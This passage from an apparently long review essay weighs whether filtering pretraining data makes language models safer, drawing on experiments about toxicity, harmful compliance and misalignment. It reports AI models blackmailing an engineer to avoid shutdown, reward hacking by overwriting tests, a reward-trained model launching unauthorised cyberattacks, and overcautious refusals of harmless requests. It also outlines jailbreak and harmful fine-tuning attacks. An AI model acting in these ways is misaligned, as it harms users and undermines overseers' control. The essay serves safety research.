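Medium or strong steering also damaged the toxic model's general ability more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare treatments with similar losses. Medium steering of the toxic model and strong steering of the clean one both gave a loss of just under 2.9. At that level, the toxic model was much better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The toxic model's advantage depends on both the test and the treatment.

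A company that controls how its model runs might accept a more toxic base model if it is easier to correct. This tradeoff is much worse for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can leave the steering off, and the untreated model scores 46 on RealToxicityPrompts instead of 31. Li, Chen and colleagues attacked their models with adversarial prompts, not fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about tamper resistance.

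### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues also wanted their model to learn about harmful subjects, but from safer text. They first had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score sample web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). For the full corpus, they used two cheaper classifiers and gave each page the higher of the two scores, because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested as a possible classifier, raised a false alarm when it gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses because of "potential radiation exposure".

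Llama rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 to explain the context and the risks. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with a caption and an invitation to comment. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The rewritten pages totalled more than 100 billion tokens.

The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They also turned the dialogues into essays about the ethics of such requests, and they call these essays moral education. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a related approach that inserts synthetic text about AI systems into the corpus.

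Attack success, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, was 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for one with the full safety treatment. Safety instruction tuning then brought the rate close to zero for every model, so a developer who stopped testing there would see little reason to change the pretraining data.

Fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, brought the differences back. The next table shows attack success after this benign fine-tuning, without the warning tokens that mark harmful passages. Each row after the second adds one ingredient.

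| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They may be right, but five points is a small difference to base this on, and both models had seen harmful requests and refusals during instruction tuning.

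The additions had a much larger effect, lowering attack success by almost 24 points from the filtered model's level. This result doesn't establish that exposure to harm was the reason. A refusal dialogue contains a harmful request but also shows someone declining it, so the improvement could come from learning to refuse. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add text that describes harmful acts accurately without condemning or refusing them.

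### Fine-tuning a filtered model to comply

Mathematics problems are a mild test. O'Brien and colleagues took two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models and fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests. One of the models had been trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The fine-tuning used 3,900 pairs of requests and harmful replies, repeated five times over 1,218 steps. They then tested the models on 250 new requests.

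On average, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, but they were substantially more vulnerable when the attacker put examples of compliance in the prompt. In biology, by contrast, the filtered models stayed below their baseline after an attack that processed about eight times as many examples.

Benign fine-tuning had quickly undone circuit breaking in the biology experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues call the method effective overall against these attempts to obtain compliance. Training the models on harmful replies rewritten to be incompetent did not work. Both models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that much larger ones would behave the same way.

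Teaching a filtered model to comply took roughly as much fine-tuning as restoring compliance in an unfiltered one, so Premise 3 has little support for this kind of behaviour.

### When the model first meets harmful subjects

The filtered models might not have seen any safety examples, or might have needed them at a particular point in training. The timing experiment by Sam and colleagues is relevant to both possibilities, because one of its four models never received the rewritten pages, refusals or warning tokens.

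With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and when a prompt contains the start of a harmful set of instructions, the most natural continuation is the next instruction. The other three models were trained on text in which someone refused or explained the danger, so they had learned other ways to continue. The safe-only model had no such examples, and it had learned enough general knowledge from safe text to attempt an answer.

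This supports adding safety material to a filtered corpus. It doesn't show that filtering itself makes a model less safe, since none of the four models was trained on the original harmful pages. The evidence for that comparison is still the five-point difference that Maini and colleagues found.

SafeBeam worked best when the material was added from the start of pretraining, while ordinary sampling worked best when it was added later. SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the warning token, which may improve with more training. Ordinary sampling, which here chose each token from the ten most probable candidates, makes no special use of that token, so safety depended mainly on what the model tended to write. Sam and colleagues hypothesise that very early safety training might teach only shallow rules.

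Models given the safety material early complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling, but refused them slightly more often under SafeBeam. Timing made no noticeable difference to responses to adversarial prompts under ordinary sampling. A developer releasing weights can't control the sampling method, so the results with ordinary sampling are more relevant, and they favour a short period of safe text before the safety material begins.

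### Harmful answers from harmless text

Even a perfect filter might leave a model able to give harmful answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* using MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and health effects. Its training text can state a relation forwards, as in "drug B leads to heart failure", or backwards, as in "heart failure can be caused by drug B". They counted only backward statements about harmful effects as dangerous, because these could answer a request for a way to cause heart failure, while the forward statement is an ordinary warning about side effects.

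The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, then trained them to refuse dangerous questions. One filter removed every dangerous statement, but the model trained on the remaining text still gave correct harmful answers to 30.6% of dangerous questions when the researchers supplied the opening of its reply, and to 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. No single document contained the dangerous answer, but the model could work it out because it had learned that drug B causes heart failure from the warnings, and how to reverse such a statement from harmless examples.

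Rewriting the dangerous statements with an explicit warning did worse, at 43.0% and 62.0%. A broader filter that removed all mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because some permitted questions were about side effects, and the filter had removed those facts.

The benign fine-tuning was also unusually similar to the attack. It used backward questions about safe effects, so the model practised the reasoning it needed for questions about dangerous ones. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might have restored less. The experiment still shows how Premise 2 can fail, since a model may still be able to produce a harmful answer after filtering has removed every explicit statement of it.

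### Safety reflections

Li, Tang and colleagues concluded that a model should learn to check its own text. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier adds a note to each stretch of up to about 100 words in the pretraining corpus, labelling it "Safe" or "Unsafe". Each unsafe note also includes a category of harm and is followed by an end-of-text marker, so the model learns to stop there. The researchers add similar notes to the replies in post-training.

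For example, researchers asked a model how to break into a car and supplied the first few words of an answer. The model finished the sentence, labelled it "Unsafe: Non-violent Illegal Acts" and stopped. A model that relies only on refusing at the beginning of its reply has no comparable way to stop once it has started answering.

They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in this way. They also trained versions with reflections at only one stage or at neither, to find out which stage mattered. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful requests under two attacks that do not change the weights.

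| Stage with reflections | Supplied opening | Adversarial prompt search on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

More than four-fifths of the improvement came from adding reflections in post-training. Adding them only in pretraining did not help, presumably because ordinary post-training taught the model to write replies without them. Adding them at both stages, rather than only in post-training, roughly halved the remaining failures under the first attack and raised the share of unsafe replies the model recognised from 80% to 91%.

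The pretraining stage mattered more when the researchers changed the weights. After adversarial fine-tuning, a model trained to produce reflections only in post-training soon stopped producing them, while the model trained on reflections at both stages complied with 7% of harmful requests. An ordinary safety-trained model and SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, each complied with more than 75%. With SafeBeam, SafeLM still complied with more than 60%.

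SafeLM also refused too many harmless requests. On one test, it followed all the instructions in only 13% of prompts, compared with 27% for the ordinary model. It refused to plan a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that this would not be culturally appropriate. Maini and colleagues had not found this problem on their own test of harmless requests that sound harmful.

The impressive result against adversarial fine-tuning depends on help from the developer. Li, Tang and colleagues mixed about 30 of each model's original post-training examples into the attacker's 330 harmful requests, so about one example in twelve worked against the attack. For the reflection model only, they also changed the chat template (the fixed text around a user's message) so that every reply had to begin with a safety note.

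A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can impose both measures, because it can add its examples to the customer's data before training and control the template afterwards. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave both out. Without them, compliance rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after adversarial fine-tuning. Li, Tang and colleagues report this limit and say that resistance to open-source fine-tuning remains unsolved.

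### Facts and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering worked on hazardous biology and failed on compliance because it can durably remove knowledge, which is precise and found in few documents, but not propensities. If they are right, the claim that models need bad data to become good applies only to propensities. They call the idea speculative, but their retest of Maini and colleagues' models is evidence for it.

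The difference is plausible because an attacker has to teach a model more to restore missing facts than to make it comply with harmful requests. When facts are unconnected, as in Deeb and Roger's test, learning one doesn't help the model infer the next, so an attacker who wants a thousand missing facts must supply all thousand. None of the 250 requests in O'Brien and colleagues' test appeared among their 3,900 training examples, but a model that learns to comply with some requests tends to comply with others, because it can already write helpful replies and only has to stop refusing.

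However, the biology and compliance experiments differed in more than the type of target. The biology models were four times as large and had no chat training. They answered test questions, whereas the compliance models responded to requests. The filters also differed in accuracy. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

Being precise and being found in few documents are also separate properties. Medical facts are precise, but Rathi and Radford found medical text scattered through most of their documents, and a document filter missed much of it. A rare style of abuse might appear in very few documents without depending on any precise fact. If a filter removed that style durably, rarity would be the important property.

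The distinction between facts and propensities also fits MedSafetyWorld poorly. The answer "drug B" is a precise fact, and the filter removed every sentence that gave it in the dangerous form, but the model recovered it from other sentences that implied it. Similarly, training on mutations in non-viral proteins restored part of the ability to predict viral ones. It may be more useful to ask whether the model can infer the missing content from the remaining text. It can usually infer rudeness or compliance but usually not an arbitrary detail of a laboratory protocol, and many facts fall somewhere in between.

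### Fraud as a hard case

Helping with fraud takes both knowledge and willingness. Suppose someone asks a model for help persuading a company's accountant to pay a false invoice. A useful answer might require facts, such as which payments the bank can reverse and how the company checks a change of account details. It also requires persuasive writing, which the model learns from millions of honest letters.

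If the hypothesis is right, a filter could remove some of the facts but would do little about the writing or the willingness. Even the facts would be hard to remove, because banks, newspapers and courts explain common frauds to prevent them, and a model could reverse those warnings as it did in MedSafetyWorld. Removing the warnings too would make the model less useful to an accountant who has received a suspicious invoice. Filtering should therefore work best on obscure details, such as a weakness in one bank's checks, and worst on the general skill of deceiving people.

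The usual attack success rate would not test this properly. Li, Tang and colleagues instructed their automated judge to count vague answers and any sign of willingness as success. In one of their examples, SafeLM's reply offered to help with tax evasion, then advised the user to consult a tax adviser about complying with the law. The reply shows a willingness to help with a harmful request but very little knowledge of tax fraud.

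A better experiment would train three models of the same size: one on the full corpus, one on the corpus without specialised facts about fraud, and one on the corpus without examples of deceptive or manipulative writing. The two filters should remove equal amounts of text and miss similar shares of the text they target. All three models would then receive the same refusal training.

The researchers would attack each model in two ways. The first would use examples of compliance that contain no information about fraud. The second would use documents covering half of the removed facts, chosen so that they give no clues about the other half. After each attack, fraud investigators could rate the models' plans, and separate tests could measure willingness and factual knowledge.

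If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the first attack should make all three models willing after a similar amount of fine-tuning, but the model without the facts should still produce worse plans. The second attack should restore the facts it covers and few of the others. If the model without deceptive writing needed ten times as much fine-tuning as the unfiltered one to become equally willing, that would refute the claim that filtering can't durably remove a propensity. The claim about facts would be in doubt if the model without them quickly regained the half that the attacker never supplied.

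## Whether filtering can prevent misaligned behaviour

A model can also behave badly when nobody has asked it to. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and may, for example, deceive them to avoid a shutdown. The web has many stories about machines that do this, and many research papers on why they might. If a model learns from this text how AI systems usually behave, it may behave the same way once someone tells it that it is an AI system. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. If they are right, a developer might prevent some misalignment by changing the corpus.

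### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on as much text as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and started their unfiltered baseline from one of that experiment's checkpoints. For another model, they removed text about AI with a keyword filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The filter removed any document containing a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer". Words such as "robot" counted only if the document also contained a negative word such as "kills".

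The filter was designed to catch all 230 hand-labelled documents about misaligned AI or similar conflicts, so it also removed a lot of harmless text. For example, it removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course but included a guest's prediction of "genocidal conflict" between humans and any equally intelligent species. It also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing examples of misaligned AI.

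Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. These documents, written in formats such as research papers, news articles and science fiction, each described an AI system in a high-stakes situation and explained why it chose one action over another. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

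To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published work about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers the model two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations from the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but not the 1,503 based on a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

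| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered, aligned-AI documents added | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Adding good examples lowered the score on article questions by 36 percentage points, and filtering lowered it by 14. The good examples also helped on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Using both methods worked best, but filtering lowered the score by only five points more than the good examples did alone.

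The comparison favours the added documents because the researchers wrote them to match the test. When they instead added classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, the benefit was much smaller. They acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason for the large improvement.

The starting score of 45% is also hard to interpret. A model that answered at random would score 50%. A model that always picked the first option would score the same, because the researchers presented every question in both orders and averaged the results. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so its score may partly reflect an inability to handle the questions. Some of the fall from 45% to 9% could then come from the model learning how an AI system is supposed to answer, rather than from losing a misaligned tendency.

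Other results show more clearly that documents can make a model choose misaligned actions. The score on article questions rose to 67.2% when the researchers added the misaligned-AI documents only during midtraining, and to 73.5%, far above chance, when they added them in a final billion tokens of training after midtraining. These late additions contained about a tenth as much synthetic text as was added in the version that ran throughout training, but had a much larger effect. The small rise from 44.7% to 50.8% is weaker evidence, especially since it almost disappeared on the textbook questions.

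### After further training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by DPO. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions. For the last column, they told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Before post-training | After, no such instruction | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
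| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned-AI documents at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned-AI documents at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The benefit of filtering fell from 14 points to four when the models received no special instruction, but was still about ten points when the researchers told them only that they were AI assistants. Training on the aligned-AI documents, whether throughout or only at the end, kept an advantage of about 20 to 24 points over the unfiltered baseline, with or without the instruction.

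Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the baseline. This resembles Li, Chen and colleagues' finding that toxic training text can make toxicity easier to correct later. But the researchers who compared these models trained only one of each kind, and the models trained on the same documents late remained more misaligned than the baseline, so it would be unwise to add such documents on purpose.

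The experiment also doesn't show how well post-training would work if it targeted the same behaviour. The post-training safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxicity, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. OLMo 2 7B, an open model that the researchers tested for comparison, chose the misaligned action 17.3% of the time without the instruction and 7.7% with it. It differs from the experimental models in many ways, but its results show that a model can score about as well without this treatment.

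Harmless fine-tuning did not undo the results. The researchers trained the models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and misalignment stayed near the level measured after post-training. This is encouraging because benign fine-tuning can easily weaken refusals. However, scores were stable for every kind of pretraining text, so the aligned-AI documents did not make models' behaviour more stable than the baseline's.

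Harmful fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained with documents about aligned AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Neither filtering nor good examples made misalignment reliably harder to teach, which is further evidence that Premise 3 does not extend to behaviour.

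### From answers to actions

Choosing between two written options is much easier than working through a long task with tools and opportunities to cheat. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to be tested realistically on such tasks. Evidence from stronger models suggests that a model's answers to questions give some indication of how it will behave, but that developers can't rely on them.

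In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. Almost all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model in a situation outside its safety training reverts to what pretraining taught it about AI systems, and that in this case it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a similar scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when they gave the AI a different name, as they had expected.

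To change those expectations, researchers trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents before teaching it to chat. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and others were stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Training on both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Anthropic has applied the methods in the post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

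This result supports the central claim of *Alignment Pretraining*, using more capable models and testing their actions. It also suggests that fiction can help, perhaps because these stories described the characters' reasoning or because the models were better at generalising from them. But the researchers added good examples rather than filtering out bad ones, so their result is not evidence for filtering.

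Post-training on carefully chosen examples also worked well. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three agent tests fell from 22% to about 1%. The starting models differed, so we can't compare this directly with the fall from 65% to 19%, but the result is a reason to doubt that developers must change pretraining to fix this kind of behaviour.

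In their experiments, models that gave better answers to open questions about values also tended to blackmail less. However, even a good score on an agent test can be misleading if the training was too similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The results from Tice and colleagues could have the same problem, because they wrote synthetic documents to match their test questions.

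### Traits in text that looks clean

A filter can remove a story about a murderous robot because the text mentions the robot. Filtering may work less well on text written by another model, which can carry traces of that model's habits without mentioning them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about cats. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student often chooses cats.

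The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards cats chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a variant called phantom transfer, in which a bias reaches the student even after rules and a language-model judge remove every answer that refers to the subject of the bias. According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), preferences can also pass between models that process images, and the effect grows with the amount of text from the teacher.

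Developers use synthetic text in midtraining, so a misaligned model that wrote some of it could in principle pass on its tendencies through documents that any content filter would approve. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Their experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a matrix of weights W₀ unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, A and B:

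W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r limits how complex the change to the weights can be, and α controls its size. In one Qwen model, training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves raised the share of answers mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, removing the standard system prompt during testing lowered the share to 12.9%. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

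Pretraining changes all the weights, so these results make subliminal learning a less serious objection to filtering a pretraining corpus. They aren't conclusive, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure. A fondness for wolves is also much simpler than a tendency to deceive. Subliminal learning shows that a filter can in principle miss a trait, but this hasn't yet been shown to happen often in pretraining.

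### Documents about cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. A coding model might replace the program that tests its answer with one that always reports success. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training a model on documents about this behaviour would make it more likely to reward hack.

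Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one claiming that Claude often engages in reward hacking and the other claiming that it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. The researchers further trained pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a favourable product review from a list of specifications.

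In their largest model, documents describing Claude as a cheat raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents saying the opposite lowered it to 3.5%. In Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the first kind raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2% and the second lowered it to 2.9%. The pattern did not hold in every model, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary. They used about 150 million tokens of documents about cheating and 92 million about not cheating, which is far more concentrated exposure than a model would get from the ordinary web.

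Realistic post-training removed most of the more serious effects, including attempts to overwrite tests. Some smaller differences remained, such as how readily a model agreed with a user's politics. The experiment therefore supports the idea that descriptions of AI can affect an AI system's behaviour, but not that filtering out those descriptions would prevent misaligned behaviour. Cheating occurred on about 3% of the tasks even in models trained on text saying that Claude never cheats.

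### When the reward teaches the behaviour

A simple form of reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in the direction

∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where x is a task, y is an attempt by the model, π(y | x) is the probability of that attempt and R(y) is its reward. The average E runs over many attempts. If replacing the test program earns as much reward as solving the problem, the update makes both more likely. The formula contains no documents from the pretraining corpus, so there is nothing for a filter to remove.

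A filter might make a model less likely to try cheating. After a light form of post-training, a model trained on documents saying that Claude never cheats tried to overwrite the tests in 0.01% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model without the documents. But reinforcement learning involves a huge number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.01% chance of including this trick, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 10,000 attempts and over 99.99% for 100,000. Once the trick succeeds and earns a reward, training can make it more common.

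The developer also can't easily filter out the ability to find such tricks. A good programmer who reads the grading code may notice the weakness without having heard of reward hacking. To keep a model from doing the same, the developer might have to remove much of what makes it useful for programming.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat, then took much more harmful actions in simulated tests when these could raise its score, including unauthorised cyberattacks. The version from before this training had already been pretrained, but it never made such attacks.

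Where no grader was apparent, the trained model seemed aligned, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. A questionnaire about power and shutdown, like the one Tice and colleagues used, could therefore miss this kind of misalignment completely. Fixing exploitable environments and checking what the model does during reinforcement learning are more direct remedies.

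### Whether pretraining still affects the outcome

Someone who favours changing the pretraining corpus can accept all this and still argue that pretraining matters. Two models might learn the same way to cheat in the same coding environment, but one might use it only there while the other cheats whenever it can. The text about AI systems in their pretraining data could help determine how far the cheating spreads.

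The most direct evidence comes from a follow-up by Hu and colleagues. They started with models that had read the documents about cheating and then received supervised training to be helpful, after which the models showed very little sign of reward-seeking. They then trained these models and others with reinforcement learning in a toy environment that encouraged cheating. All the models cheated more afterwards, but those that had read that Claude cheats sought reward substantially more often than the others. The documents had apparently left an effect that ordinary tests did not detect before reinforcement learning.

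Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents and stories also lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models continued to improve. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether the documents would help when training rewards cheating. The researchers say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of models learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

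The emergent misalignment results count against the reply, because they tested how widely bad behaviour spreads after narrow training, and better pretraining text gave no consistent protection. However, those experiments used supervised examples of bad advice, and reinforcement learning may generalise differently. The evidence supports the claim that adding many bad documents can make later reward hacking worse, but it does not yet show that filtering out the ordinary web's discussion of AI would lessen it. Researchers could test this by putting filtered models, unfiltered models and models trained on good examples through the same exploitable environments, then comparing how often they cheat on unrelated tasks.

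Filtering might still limit what a misaligned model can do. Tice and colleagues suggest removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, since these could help the model work out when someone is watching. The evidence for filtering out knowledge like this is stronger than the evidence for filtering out misaligned behaviour, though a model with a search tool could still look up the missing details.

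## What developers pay for acting at the earliest stage

Premise 5 is that the benefit of acting in pretraining outweighs what the developer loses. The benefit can be small, since Maiwald and colleagues undid the effect of their filter on viral proteins with about $80 of computing. Running a filter is fairly cheap. The developer loses more when the filter makes a mistake or removes useful text along with the hazardous.

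### Running the filter

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive filter, which used both the blocklist and the classifier throughout training, took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Less than a third of that went into running the classifier over the corpus. About half went into generating synthetic documents to train the classifier, and most of the rest into labeling examples with Llama.

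The share should fall as models grow. Suppose the developer spends a fixed amount S on preparing a classifier, which has n parameters and reads a fraction f of the D tokens in the corpus. Reading a token takes about 2n operations, while training a model with N parameters on it takes about 6N, so

share = (S + 2·n·f·D) / (6·N·D)

Model size, N, appears only in the denominator, so with the same text and filter, a model ten times as large would reduce the share from 0.83% to 0.08%. If the amount of text also grew tenfold, the share would fall to about 0.03%, because preparing the classifier would take no more compute than before.

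O'Brien and colleagues say only that filtering's share of computation may fall. Their caution is sensible, because a developer with a larger budget might also choose a larger classifier. Running a classifier as large as the model being trained on the whole corpus would take a third as much computation as training the model.

Counting operations also understates the filter's cost. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,632 chip-hours used to train one model. Even if the run included every operation in the estimate, the chips averaged less than a twentieth of the speed they reached in training, so they were probably idle most of the time. Anyone who rents chips by the hour pays for that idle time, though better engineering could remove much of it.

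### Correcting a mistake

A filter can miss a whole category of hazard. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs for an English corpus, and they list the web's many languages among the difficulties of curating training data. Their blocklist would probably miss much of the virology written in other languages if it were applied to a multilingual corpus. If nobody noticed until the model was finished, the developer could try unlearning, despite its weaknesses, or repeat pretraining.

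Removing too much text is easier to repair than removing too little, because it is easier to add knowledge to a model than to remove it. The developer already has the missing text and can train the finished model on it, just as an attacker would. This may not restore everything, since some of the protein models' mutation predictions stayed worse after their average performance had recovered. Still, developers have a reason to begin with a filter that is too broad and keep what it takes out. They then have to guard a collection of hazardous documents, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release theirs.

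Trying a filter on small models first should catch some mistakes. A compute contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, and a large company could easily afford that. But filters have had larger effects on larger models, so a small trial can underestimate the filter's effect at full size.

A rough budget, meant only as an illustration, shows how expensive a late discovery could be. It uses figures from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The chip speed and the price of $4 per chip-hour are Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions. The filter costs are those of *Deep Ignorance*, scaled up to Beam's corpus, and the sizes of the two rounds of safety training are assumed.

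| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, if the chips are as busy as in pretraining | 2,900 | $12,000 |
| Filter, at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* run | 125,000 | $500,000 |
| Supervised safety training on 100 million tokens | 12 | Under $50 |
| Safety reinforcement learning, at 5% of the main run | 353,000 | $1.4 million |
| Repeating pretraining | 2.8 million | $11 million |
| Repeating the main reinforcement learning run | 7.1 million | $28 million |

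Reinforcement learning costs more than pretraining in this budget because Reflection AI ran it on 10,500 chips for four weeks. Those were newer GB300 chips, which probably rent for more than $4 an hour, so the true cost would be higher.

A developer who repeats pretraining has to repeat the later stages too, since they adjusted weights that the new model doesn't have. The whole correction would cost nearly $40 million, compared with $1.4 million for another round of safety reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's failure records cover 22 days of pretraining and 28 days of reinforcement learning, which suggests the correction would also take at least seven weeks on the same machines. The developer might save some of this time and money by training the new model to imitate the old one, but the old model could pass on the knowledge that the new filter removes.

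A round of safety training is still much cheaper than pretraining. But as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, they lose more if they go back and start again from pretraining.

Post-training also gives a developer more chances to adjust the balance between safety and usefulness. Reflection AI trained a separate copy of Beam for safety, then merged its behaviour into the final model. During reinforcement learning, the copy became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. Merging reversed most of the decline on harmless requests and about half of the gain in refusals. Reflection AI could measure both changes and train again if it disliked the result.

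### What legitimate users lose

The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The strong filter removes any document with two terms from the list, so it would delete a leaflet explaining which vaccines are safe for people whose treatment weakens their immune system. The list also includes the names of an HIV drug and the virus that causes most cold sores.

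This filter did little harm to the model's overall MMLU score, but a serious loss in one small field could go unnoticed in an average over 57 subjects. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

Security work offers a clearer example of what defenders could lose. After OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, their safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. Those models would have been much less useful if their developers had filtered out knowledge of hacking. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google and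 Microsoft, argued that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers.

The Hugging Face case also shows that filtering isn't the only safeguard that makes a model less useful for harmless requests. In its developer's own safety tests, Beam refuses or redirects 18.5% of them. Premise 5 should therefore compare a filter's losses with those of the safeguards it would replace or supplement. After a refusal, users at least know to look elsewhere, whereas a filtered model may give them a confident wrong answer, as the medical models did when they attributed botulism to bullying or cell division.

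Filters can also remove some people's writing more than others'. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of cultural bias in content moderation, one by Welbl and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues. A toxicity classifier might, for example, rate harmless sentences in a minority dialect as offensive because it associates some of the dialect's words with insults. The filtered data would then contain less of that dialect, and a model trained on it might serve the dialect's speakers worse. This is mainly a problem for filters aimed at behaviour, which also have the weakest evidence of a lasting benefit.

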